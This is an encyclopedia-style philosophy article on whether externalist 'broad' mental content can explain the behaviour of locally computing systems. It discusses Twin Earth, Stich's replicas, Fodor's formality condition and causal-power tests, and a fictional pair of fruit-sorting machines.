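# Causal and explanatory relevance of broad content in locally computing systems

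## Broad content, local computation and what it takes to explain behaviour

In the philosophy of mind, the content of a thought or other internal state is what that state represents. For instance, the belief that water is a liquid at room temperature represents a substance as having a property, and it is true if the substance has that property. Everyday explanations of behaviour rely on content. PhilPapers' *Externalism and Mental Causation* gives the example of someone who puts a bucket over a fire partly because they believe the water in it is frozen. A belief that the water was steaming hot would not explain this action.

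Many philosophers hold that the content of a thought depends partly on things outside the thinker, such as the chemistry of the local lakes. But a computing system changes state according to its current state and its inputs. If a thought is about water partly because of what is in the lakes, or what happened in the past, it is unclear how its being about water could help explain what a brain or a machine does next. This difficulty is one branch of the problem of mental causation, which asks how minds affect what bodies do.

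### Why content might depend on the surroundings

The standard case comes from Hilary Putnam's *Meaning and Reference* (1973), and *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975) presents it at greater length. Twin Earth is an imaginary planet that resembles Earth in nearly every way. The liquid in its lakes looks and tastes like water, quenches thirst, and is called "water" by the English speakers there, but instead of H2O it is a compound with a long chemical formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. The case is set in 1750, when no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar lives on Earth, and his counterpart on Twin Earth matches him in appearance, feelings and interior monologue. Yet Oscar's word "water" applies to H2O, and his counterpart's applies to XYZ. Since the two men are the same on the inside, their internal states alone cannot determine what their words apply to.

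Putnam denies that in 1750 the word covered both liquids. He argues that a speaker who points at a glass and says "this is water" means to pick out whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, and scientists may need a long time to find out what counts as the same. So a speaker of 1750 who called XYZ "water" would have made a mistake, which later chemistry could expose without any change in the word's meaning. *Externalism without Essentialism*, a later paper, argues that Putnam's verdict on Twin Earth needs essentialism about natural kinds (roughly, the doctrine that a kind has its underlying nature by necessity), from which Putnam came to distance himself.

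The water case also has a smaller flaw. Human bodies consist largely of water, so Oscar's counterpart could not be an exact duplicate of him. Putnam's other cases avoid this problem. Suppose that people on Twin Earth make their pots out of molybdenum and call the metal "aluminum". A shopper there and a shopper on Earth, neither of whom knows any metallurgy, could be alike inside and still mean different metals by the word. Putnam also said that he had exactly the same concept of an elm as of a beech. His word "elm" still applied to elms and only elms, because he relied on other speakers who could tell the trees apart.

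The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* credits Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge with extending this point from words to thoughts. Oscar's counterpart has never seen water or talked about it, so it is hard to see how he could have beliefs about it. Burge added a case in which the difference in belief depends on how other people use a word rather than on chemistry. A man believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. The belief is false, because arthritis is a disease of the joints. If the same man, unchanged inside, lived in a community that used "arthritis" for rheumatoid ailments in general, he would have a different belief, which might be true.

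An intrinsic property is one that does not depend on a thing's environment. A penny's shape is intrinsic, but its being in somebody's pocket is not, since an exact duplicate could lie in the street. *Narrow content* is content that any two systems must share if they are intrinsically alike, whatever their surroundings. *Broad content* is what a state represents when this depends partly on the system's environment or history. Two systems with the same local states but different environments or histories are *twins*. Twins share their narrow content but may differ in broad content.

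Some philosophers reject the lesson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Gabriel Segal's argument from concepts such as phlogiston, the stuff that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Phlogiston does not exist, so the world cannot supply the concept's content in the way that lakes are supposed to supply the content of "water". Yet chemists reasoned with the concept and acted on it. People who believe in a substance will draw the same inferences whether or not it exists, which suggests that the content that explains their behaviour is narrow. Other philosophers give many beliefs both a broad and a narrow content. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020, 58% of the 1,514 philosophers who answered accepted or leaned towards externalism about mental content (the view that it depends on the environment), and 26% accepted or leaned towards internalism. The puzzle arises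 for externalists who also want content to explain what people do.

### Local computation

The other half of the puzzle goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 description of a computing machine. The machine has a finite number of internal conditions and a tape of squares that bear symbols. It scans one square at a time, and *Turing on Computation, Memory and Behavior* quotes Turing's remark that the scanned symbol is the only one of which the machine is "so to speak ...". An earlier symbol can affect the machine later if it changed the machine's condition when it was scanned. Turing modelled the machine on a human clerk working with pencil and paper. *Review of 'The Logic of Mind'* discusses the passage in which he says that the clerk's behaviour depends on the symbols in view and the clerk's "state of mind" at that moment.

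The general form is a transition rule. Call the internal condition of a system at a time, described without reference to anything outside it or to its past, its *local state*. Then:

- next local state = *f*(present local state, present input)
- output = *g*(present local state, present input)

Neither *f* nor *g* takes as an argument what lies beyond the sensors or how the system came to be as it is. If two systems with the same *f* and *g* start in the same local state and receive the same inputs, their first outputs and second states will match. The same reasoning applies at each later step, so their outputs and states will match for as long as they run. The past matters because it put each system into its present state, but further facts about it don't help predict the next step for someone who already knows the rule, the present state and the input.

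In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2012) argues that a physical object computes only if its physical states reliably follow the rule that defines the computation. This requirement keeps an arbitrary rock or wall from counting as running whatever program one likes, and it makes computation a matter of the object's own causal workings.

Jerry Fodor drew out what this means for psychology in his paper on "methodological solipsism" (1980), reprinted in Haugeland's *Mind Design*. Fodor argued that if mental processes are computations, they operate on internal representations by virtue of something like their shapes, not their truth or reference. If the senses are devices that write symbols on the machine's tape, the next step depends on what they write, and it would be the same if a demon at a typewriter wrote those symbols in order to deceive. Fodor's example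 was Terry Winograd's program of the early 1970s, which took instructions in English, stacked simulated blocks and reported where it had put them. Fodor called it "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot", because the programmer had arranged the machine's memory as it would have been if the blocks were real.

Fodor's example shows how little a computation depends on the objects it is supposedly about. Concluding from it that broad content explains nothing requires further premises about causes, which come from the argument that broad content has no causal role.

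### The twin sorters

Two fruit-sorting machines illustrate the problem in a simple form. The machines and all the numbers are fictional. Each machine has a sensor that gives every passing fruit a reading between 0 and 1. If the reading exceeds 0.6, the machine enters internal state H; otherwise it enters state L. On the next step, the machine opens its reject gate if it is in H and keeps it shut if it is in L. The two machines have the same parts and follow the same rule.

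The two sorting machines have different histories. Workers tuned the first in a peach orchard, where high readings correlate with bruising. They adjusted the threshold until the machine threw out most of the bruised peaches and kept most of the sound ones, and they settled on 0.6. Other workers tuned the second machine on plums, where high readings correlate with mould, and they also happened to settle on 0.6. Neither machine stores any record of its tuning apart from the threshold, so the two are internally identical.

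In the peach orchard, the sensor reads above 0.6 for 90 of every 100 bruised peaches and 10 of every 100 sound ones. If 100 of each pass the sensor, the gate swings 100 times, 90 of them for bruised peaches. The two rates depend on the orchard as well as on the machine, and so does the share of rejected peaches that are bruised. If only 100 peaches in 1,000 were bruised, the gate would swing for 90 bruised peaches and 90 sound ones, even though the machine had not changed.

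To work out what H represents, it helps to separate a *vehicle*, the internal state or structure that carries a content, from the content itself. In a brain the vehicle might be the firing of a particular set of neurons. In the sorters it is H, perhaps a voltage in a circuit, and an engineer would measure the same voltage in both machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes a family of theories on which a state represents whatever stands in the right causal relation to it, much as a photograph is of Judy and not her identical twin Trudy because Judy was in front of the camera. Some versions add natural selection or individual learning to pick out which causes count. When PhilPeople asked what grounds a state's being about something, "causal/teleological" was the most popular answer, though only 35% of 717 respondents chose it. On many theories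 of this sort, H means "bruised" in the peach sorter and "mouldy" in the plum sorter.

One objection is that ten sound peaches in every hundred put the peach sorter into H, so H might mean "bruised, or sound but with a high reading". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it has no agreed solution. The sorter's tuning suggests an answer in this case. The workers kept the threshold at 0.6 because it caught bruised fruit, even though it also rejected some sound peaches, so H is false when a sound peach triggers it. A more difficult objection is that H means only "reading above 0.6". Both machines would then share that content, and there would be no broad content to explain. Someone who takes this view would need to explain what it would be for either machine to make an error about fruit.

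A sceptic may also doubt that a fruit sorter represents anything, or may say that it does so only because of the people who use it. A percent sign means percent because people have settled on using it that way, and H may mean "bruised" because growers want to get rid of bruised peaches. Philosophers call such meaning derived, and most causal theories aim to explain the underived meaning that thoughts seem to have. The doubt is reasonable, but the sorters stand in for systems with a stronger claim to content, such as animals and people. They raise the same problem as those systems because the same local rule can operate in sorters with different surroundings and histories.

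### Causes and relevant properties

All sides in this debate can accept that H causes the gate to swing. They disagree about which of H's properties are relevant to its doing so. Suppose that Alice sneezes and Bob catches her cold. The sneeze was a single event that was both a loud noise and an emission of viruses. The loud noise caused Bob's cold, since the loud noise was the sneeze, but its loudness had nothing to do with his falling ill. This example comes from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation*, which uses "efficacy" for events and "relevance" for their properties. A property of a cause has *causal relevance* when the effect occurs because the cause has that property.

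When a property of a cause is relevant, it is relevant to some particular feature of the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* gives the example of a square paperweight dropped into soft clay. Its shape accounts for the outline of the dent and its mass for the depth, but its colour accounts for neither. The entry also borrows an example from Fred Dretske, in which a soprano sings a high note and a glass shatters. The sound may well have a meaning, but the glass breaks because of the sound's acoustic properties, and would have broken just the same if the sound had meant something else. The worry is that H's meaning "bruised" is as irrelevant to H's effects as the sound's meaning is to the shattering.

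One test of whether a property is relevant to an effect is to ask whether the effect would have occurred without it. Someone who slipped on a banana peel would have stayed upright if the peel had not been slippery, but would still have fallen if it had been green instead of yellow. This test is too easy to pass. A fire that melts a piece of wax also gives off smoke, and because smoke and heat occur together, it may be true that the wax would not have melted without the smoke, even though it was the heat that melted it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore adds a condition that rules out properties that merely accompany the one responsible. Much of the argument over broad content is about whether it merely accompanies the responsible property, as smoke accompanies heat, and about what to hold fixed when testing this.

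It also depends on what is being explained. A blink and a wink can involve the same eyelid movement, but a person winks on purpose, to catch someone's attention. Similarly, when someone reaches for a drink of water, physiology may completely explain the arm's path without explaining why the movement was an attempt to get water. The sorters have no purposes of their own, but their behaviour can also be described in two ways. On a reading of 0.7, both gates swing through the same arc. Described in relation to things outside the machines, the peach sorter rejects a bruised peach and the plum sorter rejects a mouldy plum. The reading, the threshold and the wiring are enough to tell a mechanic why the gate swung just now. They don't tell a grower why so few bruised peaches end up in the crates, because even a complete wiring diagram would contain nothing about bruises.

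## The argument that broad content does no causal work

A grower who asks why so few bruised peaches reach the crates might hear that the sorter detects bruises. That answer mentions what H represents, and many philosophers have argued that, as a claim about causes, it must be wrong. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A system's output depends only on its local state and its present input.
2. Twins share their local states but may differ in broad content.
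3. So broad content can vary, while the local state and the input stay the same, without any change in the output.
4. If a property can vary, while other conditions stay the same, without any change in an effect, then the property is not causally relevant to that effect.
5. So broad content is not causally relevant to output.

The argument depends mainly on three premises: the locality premise (the first), the externalist premise (the second) and the relevance test (the fourth).

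The two fruit sorters fit this pattern. They give the same output for every reading, even though H means "bruised" in the peach sorter and "mouldy" in the plum sorter. If the growers swapped the machines, the plum sorter would sort the peaches exactly as the peach sorter did. Yet if a machine's history determines what H means, H would still mean "mouldy" in the plum sorter at first.

### Stich's replicas

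Stephen Stich (1978) gave an early version of the argument in *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*. He imagined a technology for copying people atom for atom, and proposed that a psychology that aims to explain behaviour should use only properties that a person shares with every such copy. He called this the principle of psychological autonomy, and it excludes some familiar properties. Suppose Jones writes in an exam that there is no greatest prime number. Jones may know this, or merely believe it on the word of someone who was guessing. Jones would write the same answer either way, so Stich concluded that what knowledge adds to belief is irrelevant to psychology.

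To show that the principle excludes many beliefs as well, Stich assumed that if one person's belief is true and another's is false, they are not the same belief. He then described four pairs of physically identical people. In the first, Stich believes that he has tasted a 1962 Château d'Yquem. A replica of him made this morning would sincerely say the same, but it has never tasted wine, so its belief is false. In the second, someone freezes Stich, ships him to Iceland and thaws him a century or two later. He would still believe that it was the twentieth century and that there were strawberry farms nearby, but both beliefs would be false. The other two cases use Twin Earth. In one, a man falsely believes that lizards dissolve in water, while his counterpart has a true belief about what lizards do in XYZ.

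In each case the two people share everything that may be used in an autonomous psychology, but they differ in what they believe. The wine and freezer examples show that such cases don't require a second planet, because almost any belief about oneself, or about the present time and place, can be used to construct one.

Stich did not claim to have shown that no psychological laws mention beliefs. His conclusion depended on the autonomy principle, for which he offered little support. In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (reprinted in 2011), he recalled that he had thought the principle obvious and widely shared, and that critics had since attacked both it and the claim that replicas can differ in belief. The assumption about true and false beliefs is also less secure than it seems. If Jones and Smith each expect to win the next presidential election, it is as natural to say that they have the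 same belief as to say that they have different ones. Stich conceded this in an appendix to the 1978 paper.

One response is to divide each belief into an inner part, which replicas share, and a set of relations to the world. Psychology could then keep the inner part. Stich doubted that the inner part would be a belief. It doesn't determine whom or what the replicas are thinking about, or whether they are right, and there is little reason to call a state a belief if it is about nothing and is neither true nor false. Defenders of narrow content have had to answer this objection ever since.

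### Fodor's formality condition

Stich's principle was a rule for psychologists. Two years later, in the 1980 paper that Haugeland reprinted, Fodor reached a similar restriction from a theory of how minds work. He claimed that mental processes respond to the form of representations and not to their meaning, and he called this the "formality condition". He admitted that the condition was not very clear, since nobody had a full list of the properties that count as matters of meaning.

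Fodor supported the condition with a point about rules. The rules "if it is raining, take an umbrella" and "if you believe that it is raining, take an umbrella" illustrate it. They can require different things, because people are sometimes wrong about the weather. But a person would try to follow both in the same way, by finding out whether it is raining, and could then do nothing further to make their action depend on the rain itself. He compared a rule that told people to act on a fact whether or not they believed it to the advice "buy low, sell high". The argument is persuasive about what a mind can respond to, but it leaves open whether the truth of a belief might help explain how the action turns out.

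Fodor held that thoughts affect behaviour in virtue of their content, provided that every difference in content comes with a difference in form. Oedipus courts a woman whom he thinks of as Jocasta. If he had thought of her as his mother, he would have behaved very differently, and these two ways of thinking of her can be two forms of representation in his head. The formality condition excludes differences in content that come with no difference in form, such as those between the thoughts of twins.

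Fodor also restricted what he was trying to explain. When Elizabeth Bennet is rude to Darcy, she insults the man she will marry. Fodor expected a theory of the mental causes of behaviour to explain her act as rudeness, but not as an insult to her future husband. So "output" in the locality premise excludes many true descriptions of what people do.

The same paper contains a more practical argument, which is much less convincing. Fodor thought that a psychology relating thoughts to their objects would need laws about those objects, and therefore scientific descriptions of them, such as "NaCl" for salt. Psychologists would then have to wait for the other sciences to finish. But ecologists relate foxes to rabbits without a complete biochemistry of rabbits, and the orchard workers could find out what puts the sorter into H without a finished theory of bruising. Even if Fodor were right, he would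 have shown only that such explanations are hard to find.

### The soprano, the coin and the computer

Dretske's example of the soprano raises the worry without relying on any theory of computation. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* traces the example to a 1988 book and explains its role there. Dretske thought that the meanings of beliefs, unlike the meaning of the song, help to explain what happens, and that they could do so only if they were causally relevant. He therefore needed to explain how the meaning of a belief differs from the meaning of the song. The sorters may already show one difference. The meaning of the song had no part in making glass fragile, whereas the workers chose the threshold of 0.6 because it caught bruised fruit.

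Jaegwon Kim's version of the problem is about remoteness. The content of a thought may depend on lakes, other speakers and events long past, and it is unclear how such remote facts could explain why the thinker's muscles contract here and now. Figdor (2008), in *Semantic Externalism and the Mechanics of Thought*, notes that Kim calls this the problem of extrinsic mental properties, and that it has no essential connection with computers. Remote facts often explain present events by leaving traces, as a fire decades ago can explain a scar. But twins whose thoughts differ in broad content carry the same traces, so the traces alone seem to explain the contractions.

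The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with a vending machine analogy taken from Fodor. A coin is a quarter partly because a United States mint made it. The machine responds only to the coin's intrinsic features, so it would respond the same way to a good enough counterfeit. Its designers can ignore where coins come from because nearly everything with the right features is a real quarter. The analogy also raises a problem for narrow content, since nobody supposes that a quarter and a perfect counterfeit share a "narrow value" that explains why both of them work.

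In 1990 Ned Block posed a paradox about computation, which Figdor quotes, in which three claims all seem true but also seem incompatible. The claims are that the content of a thought is causally relevant to behaviour, that this content comes down to the meanings of internal representations, and that internal processors are sensitive to the "syntactic forms" of representations and not to their meanings.

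Unlike the argument from twins, Block's paradox is stated without reference to the environment. Figdor points out that, as it stands, it counts against narrow meanings as much as broad ones, so retreating to narrow content would not escape it. But the paradox may rule out too much. "Syntax" can mean either a representation's physical structure or something like its grammatical role, such as being a noun. Computational psychologists appeal to both. If a grammatical role can be causally relevant because it depends on physical structure, it is unclear why a narrow meaning couldn't be relevant for the same reason. Figdor concludes that the paradox's real target must be meaning that depends on the environment.

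### The exclusion problem

This argument is easily confused with the exclusion problem. Suppose that a mental property depends entirely on a physical property of the brain, as pain might depend on the firing of certain neurons. If the physical property is enough to produce the behaviour, the mental property seems to contribute nothing. This reasoning assumes that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, and that behaviour does not routinely have two independent sufficient causes. It doesn't rely on twin cases, and it applies even to mental properties that are entirely local. As the Stanford entry notes, it also threatens the causal relevance of the properties that biologists and geologists study. *Is There a Problem with Mental Causation?* finds arguments of this kind in Block, in Kim, and in Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit. All of them also wrote about content, which may be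 one reason the two problems are confused.

The sorters help to show how the exclusion problem differs from the argument from twins. Suppose a sorter is in H whenever a certain voltage is between 3 and 5 volts, and the voltage is now 4.1. The exclusion problem is about what being in H adds to being at 4.1 volts, whereas the argument from twins is about what meaning "bruised" adds to being in H.

An answer to the question about H may therefore not help with the question about its meaning. The Stanford entry describes Sydney Shoemaker's proposal that the causal powers of a mental property are some of the powers of the physical property that realises it. Being in H gives a machine the power to open its gate, and being at 4.1 volts gives it that power along with others, so the two need not compete. That may be right about H, but both sorters could be at 4.1 volts, with all the same powers, while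 only one was in a state that meant "bruised". Identifying the mental property with the physical one does not help either, because one voltage cannot be identical with two different meanings.

Macdonald and Macdonald make a subtler proposal in *How to be Psychologically Relevant*. They argue that a single event can be an instance of two properties, and they apply this to properties that depend on history. Two butterflies might both have bottle-green wings, one because the colour warns predators of a foul taste and the other because it hid the butterfly's ancestors among green leaves. Given the history of the first butterfly's colour, its having warning colours is the same event as its having green wings. Similarly, H's meaning "bruised" on some occasion could be the same event that opens the gate.

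Macdonald and Macdonald accept that this does not yet make the meaning relevant. They discuss Block's example, in which the same free electrons account for a rise in both an object's thermal conductivity and its electrical conductivity. If the increased conduction of heat sets off an explosion, the electrical change seems irrelevant, even if the two changes were a single event.

The independence also holds in the other direction. If psychologists used only narrow content, twins would pose no problem, because they share it, but someone could still ask what narrow content adds to the firing of the neurons.

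### Testing the premises

Internalists about content reject the externalist premise, so they need not consider the rest of the argument. Anyone who accepts that premise has to examine the other two.

In his later paper, Stich agreed with Michael Devitt that a brain state has syntactic structure because of the way it interacts with other states of the system. Syntax is then a matter of relations, but these are all inside the system, so twins still share them. The locality premise therefore doesn't require symbols to have shapes that a scientist could read off a piece of brain tissue.

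Figdor accepts that computers work by means of the physical structure of their representations, but objects more radically that no one has shown this structure to be wholly intrinsic. Something can be inside a system without being intrinsic to it, much as a ring in a drawer may be a wedding ring because of a ceremony that took place elsewhere. If a brain structure counted as the kind of structure it is partly because of the thinker's surroundings, broad content might depend on such structures, and physically matched thinkers in different surroundings might not share them.

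Figdor draws on chemistry and neuroscience. Some theoretical chemists argue from quantum mechanics that a molecule has a definite structure only when it interacts with something else. Neuroscientists identify brain areas partly by what those areas do. For example, they named the fusiform face area for its selective response to faces.

Figdor uses mirror-image molecules to answer the objection that two physically identical states will do the same things however scientists classify them. These molecules have the same atoms in the same internal arrangement but can have different effects. One form of the drug ketamine is an anaesthetic, and its mirror image is a stimulant that can cause psychic disorders. Figdor argues that handedness is extrinsic because it depends on the surrounding space. For example, sliding a cardboard "b" around a tabletop will never make it match a "d", but picking it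 up and turning it over will.

Even if handedness is extrinsic, the ketamine example doesn't apply to the twins, because anyone who describes a pair of twins can require them to match in handedness too. If they match, the example gives no reason to think that a history among peaches would make a further difference. The face area shows that scientists find it useful to classify parts of the brain by their relations to the world, but not that neurons respond to anything beyond what reaches them. Figdor concludes only that computation is compatible with broad content's having effects, and that those who say otherwise bear the burden of proof. They seem able to meet it in the case of the sorters, where an engineer would measure the same voltage in both machines.

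The relevance test has a more serious problem, because taken literally it is false. A reading of 0.7 opens the gate by putting the machine into H. If H stays the same, changing the earlier reading makes no difference to the gate, but nobody would conclude that the reading was irrelevant. Whenever a cause works through an intermediate state, holding that state constant hides the cause's influence.

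The sorter's tuning is a cause of this kind. It contributed to today's swing of the gate by setting the threshold at 0.6, and it makes no further difference once the threshold is in place. So the comparison of twins shows that broad content adds nothing to a local state that is already there, but leaves open whether the facts that give the state its content helped to produce it. This helps defenders of broad content somewhat, but not enough, because the workers' experience with bruised peaches could explain the threshold even if H meant nothing.

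Rowlands (1988), in *Anomalism, Supervenience, and Explanation in Cognitive Psychology*, doubts that a property needs causal power to explain an effect. Sally may want something because it belongs to Fred, and a bridge may collapse because there were no rods underneath it. According to Rowlands, both explanations are good, even though neither belonging to Fred nor the absence of rods has causal power. Sally is a doubtful example, because she would want the thing just as much if she wrongly believed that it was Fred's. The bridge is a better example, but rods would have kept it up, whereas a different meaning for H would not have kept the gate shut. A defender of broad content still needs to find something that would have been different if the content had been different.

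The main replies to the argument part company with it in different places:

- Some philosophers describe behaviour widely, by its relation to things outside the system, and deny that twins have the same output, a move that Fodor attacked in 1991.
- Dretske allows that local properties explain why a movement happens now, and tries to explain why the system came to be wired so that this state causes that movement.
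- Jackson and Pettit deny that a property has to produce an effect in order to explain it, since it may be enough that the property ensures that some producing cause is present.
- Stephen Yablo rejects the relevance test on the ground that the full local state may contain much more than the effect needed.
- Philosophers who analyse causation in terms of interventions question whether a fair test of content's relevance should keep the local state constant.
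- Frances Egan accepts that the computation runs without help from content, and uses content to connect it with the task that the system performs in its normal surroundings.
- Other philosophers set out to explain why a movement succeeded, and not why it occurred.

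## Describing behaviour by its relation to the environment, and Fodor's reply

The simplest reply to the argument from twins is that the twins behave differently. When Oscar drills a well because he wants water, he is drilling for water. His counterpart makes the same movements but wants XYZ, or "twin-water", and so is drilling for twin-water. Both are *widely described behaviour*, meaning behaviour described by its relation to things outside the system and not only as movement. If output includes such behaviour, the locality premise is false, because two systems with the same local state and input can produce different outputs.

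The reply fits the way people ordinarily explain actions. However, it is difficult to show that the twins' behaviours differ in more than how an observer describes them.

### Burge on causes and kinds

Burge, who devised the arthritis case, argued that scientists, including psychologists, often classify things by their relations to an environment. Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, quotes his remark that "causation is local". Burge accepted that the environment affects a person's movements only by affecting the person's body. But he thought that the kind of state a person is in, or the kind of action they perform, may still depend on their surroundings.

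This distinction answers Fodor's objection in *Psychosemantics* (1987). Fodor argued that if different liquids gave the twins' thoughts different causal powers while leaving their brains exactly alike, some "crazy" mechanism would have to connect the lakes with the thoughts. Egan replies that Burge needs no such mechanism, because on Burge's view the lakes help determine which kind of thought each twin has but do not act on anyone's thoughts at a distance.

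Other sciences often classify things by their origins or surroundings. Geologists separate igneous from sedimentary rocks by how they formed. If animals exactly like pterodactyls evolved from some other stock, biologists would count them as a new species. *Relational Properties, Causal Powers and Psychological Laws* (Crawford 2003) discusses Burge's own example of two organs that are alike inside, one of which pumps blood and the other digestive waste. Either could do the other's job if a surgeon exchanged them, but a biologist who wants to know what organs do in their normal surroundings would call only one of them a heart. Burge also held that David Marr's computational theory of vision identifies visual states partly by what normally causes them, but Egan disputes this reading.

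Baker (1994), in *Content and Context*, adds that the same mechanism can carry out different processes. The mechanism in a cash machine, for example, could instead dispense green slips with numbers identifying the employees a manager should lay off.

So a classification can be scientific without being local, but the examples are less helpful about causes. A rock's volcanic origin may explain how it came to have its crystals, but a rock with the same structure and a different origin would be just as hard to break. In *Burge on Mental Causation*, Delić (2019) makes a related objection to Burge's later work, arguing that Burge cannot rely on how scientists classify and explain without also giving an account of mental causation.

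### The objection from redescription

Fodor imagined calling every particle in the universe an H-particle while a certain dime of his is heads up, and a T-particle while it is tails up. He could then change every particle from one kind to the other by turning over the dime. These labels would not help physicists explain anything they could not already explain, though a physicist might insist that the two kinds have different effects, since H-particles cause H-particle interactions and T-particles cause T-particle interactions. Fodor suspected that "water-thoughts cause water-behaviour" was the same sort of claim.

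Egan agrees that the H-particle theory is useless, but she thinks this is because its classification of particles explains nothing, not because the classification is relational. In her view, we have to look at psychology to find out whether broad content explains anything. She also warns defenders of broad content against arguing in a circle. If the only reason to say that the twins behave differently is that they have different intentions, their behaviour cannot be evidence that their mental states differ.

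Even a genuine difference in the twins' behaviour would not be enough to show that their mental states differ. Egan imagines two physically identical answering machines. One, built for the singles market, plays "I love you. Please leave a message." The other belongs to the Isle of View Hotel and plays the hotel's name, which sounds the same. A linguist would assign the two messages different structures and meanings, but the difference comes from where the owners use the machines. In the same way, the twins' surroundings might account for the difference between drilling for water and drilling for twin-water.

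Egan also uses this example against Fodor, who had argued that if the twins' different behaviour showed that their mental states differed, it would also show that their brain states differed, which is absurd. The answering machines show that different behaviour need not imply a difference in either mental states or brain states.

### Fodor's two tests

Fodor gave a fuller answer in *A Modal Argument for Narrow Content* (1991). It starts from a schema for comparing two causes, C1 and C2, and their effects, E1 and E2:

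- C1 has the property CP1, where C2 has CP2.
- E1 has the property EP1, where E2 has EP2.
- If C1 had had CP2 instead of CP1, E1 would have had EP2 instead of EP1, and if C2 had had CP1 instead of CP2, E2 would have had EP1 instead of EP2.

Let C1 be Oscar's desire and C2 his counterpart's. CP1 is being about water, and CP2 is being about twin-water. The effects are two episodes of drilling, which differ in that one is drilling for water and the other for twin-water. Fodor accepted that this case fits the schema. If Oscar's desire had been about twin-water, he would have been drilling for twin-water. But Fodor denied that the difference between the desires is a difference in causal power, and he thought that only differences in causal power matter to a science that explains behaviour.

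One of Fodor's tests for causal powers was already in *Psychosemantics*. According to this cross-context test, two things have the same causal powers if they would have the same effects in the same setting. To compare two people's biceps, for example, we have to see how they do with the same chair, because it doesn't help to know that one can lift a loose chair while the other can't lift a chair nailed to the floor. Gaukroger (2016) defends the test in *Why Broad Content Can't Influence Behaviour* with the example of a toaster, which has the power to make toast even if nobody has ever plugged it in.

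The test rules out some behaviour described by its relation to the environment. Oscar drinks water and his counterpart drinks XYZ, but if someone secretly swapped the two men, each would drink what the other used to drink. The difference depends on what is in the glass, just as what a sorter rejects depends on the orchard it is in.

Other descriptions still apply after the exchange. If Oscar wakes up on Twin Earth, unaware that he has moved, and asks for "water", he is still asking for the stuff he grew up with, so a waiter who brings him XYZ has not brought him what he asked for. Fodor conceded that, wherever the twins speak, one asks for water and the other for twin-water, and he recognised that this remaining difference was the real challenge to his view.

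Fodor therefore added another requirement. A difference between CP1 and CP2 is a difference in causal power only if it is not a conceptual truth that causes that differ in this way have effects that differ as EP1 and EP2 do. Baker calls this the no-conceptual-connection test. Someone with a brother or sister has the "power" to have sons who are nephews, but only because of what the words mean. Fodor thought that water-thoughts were like this. Digging counts as drilling for water partly because a desire for water motivates it, so nobody needs to discover that desires for water lead to drilling for water and not for twin-water.

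Being a planet is also a relational property, since a planet is a body that revolves around a star. A molecule-for-molecule duplicate drifting through empty space would not be a planet. But astronomers had to find out that planets move in ellipses, so being a planet passes the test. A meteor's power to make craters passes for the same reason.

Stich found a way round the requirement. Suppose that water is George Bush's favourite drink. Oscar's thoughts are then about Bush's favourite drink, and his counterpart's are about twin-water. It is not a conceptual truth that thoughts that differ in *this* way lead to water-behaviour in Oscar and twin-water-behaviour in his counterpart, because Bush might have preferred something else. The same difference between their thoughts would therefore meet the requirement when described this way.

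Fodor therefore also required that, for any property B of water-behaviour, such as having to do with Bush's favourite drink, it not be a conceptual truth that if someone has water-thoughts, their behaviour has B. He argued that water-thoughts fail this requirement, because they lead by definition to water-behaviour, and so to behaviour with all the properties that water-behaviour has. He contrasted this with a case in which thinking about topology causes headaches. Because headaches are painful, someone who thinks about topology ends up in a painful state, but this is not a conceptual truth, since thinking about topology might not have caused headaches.

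Adams (1993), in *Fodor, Adams and Causal Properties*, calls Fodor's argument an unsuccessful revival of the Logical Connection Argument, which holds that reasons cannot cause actions because the two are logically linked. The usual reply is that "the cause of the fire caused the fire" is trivially true, yet something did cause the fire. This reply does not fully answer Fodor, because he was asking about properties. A dropped match may have caused the fire, but it did so by being hot, not by being the cause of the fire. Adams reports that Lilly-Marlene Russow objected to his criticism on this ground, among others.

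The test's reliance on the notion of a conceptual truth is a more serious weakness. Wilson (1992), in *Individualism, Causal Powers, and Explanation*, points out that the test needs a sharp line between statements true because of what words mean and statements true because of how the world is. Many philosophers doubt that such a line exists, and Fodor had criticised his opponents for relying on one. *Causal powers and conceptual connections* (1992) argues that Fodor interprets his own condition inconsistently, and that no consistent interpretation gives the results he claims.

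### Two quiz shows

Baker tries to beat the test on its own terms. English speakers use "jade" for two different minerals, jadeite and the less valuable nephrite. She imagines another community that speaks much like English speakers but uses the word only for jadeite. A lives in the English-speaking community, and B, A's physical duplicate, lives in the other. Neither knows there are two kinds of tough green stone. Because of how their neighbours use the word, A's "jade" beliefs are about jadeite or nephrite, while B's are about jadeite alone.

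Each appears on a quiz show, where the host holds up a piece of nephrite and asks what it is. Each answers, "The stone is jade." A's audience applauds, because in A's community nephrite is a kind of jade. B's audience groans. A wins the grand prize and can retire, while B goes back to a dreary job.

The example fits Fodor's schema. The two beliefs differ in their truth conditions, and the two answers differ in that one wins and the other loses. According to Baker, A's answer would have lost if A's belief had had the truth conditions of B's. Conceptual analysis could not reveal that a belief with certain truth conditions leads to a winning answer, since the same words would win nothing at a dinner party. Baker concludes that broad content passes the test. She answers the possible objection that psychologists have no interest in quiz-show prizes by arguing that Fodor meant his condition to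 be general, and that a psychologist treating an underachieving child may care a great deal about right and wrong answers.

But A probably did not win because of what A believed. Suppose B had appeared on A's show shortly after moving to A's town, before learning the local meaning of "jade". B would have made the same sounds and won, even though the belief behind them was false. A well-trained parrot might have won too. If A had appeared on B's show, A would have lost. In each case the result depends on the stone, the sounds and what the judges take the word to mean, and the contestant's belief could differ without changing it. Baker's claim about how A might have lost seems true because it is natural to imagine A growing up in the other community and competing on its show. The community's use of the word fixes both the content of A's belief and the judges' verdict, so the two go together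 even if neither produces the other.

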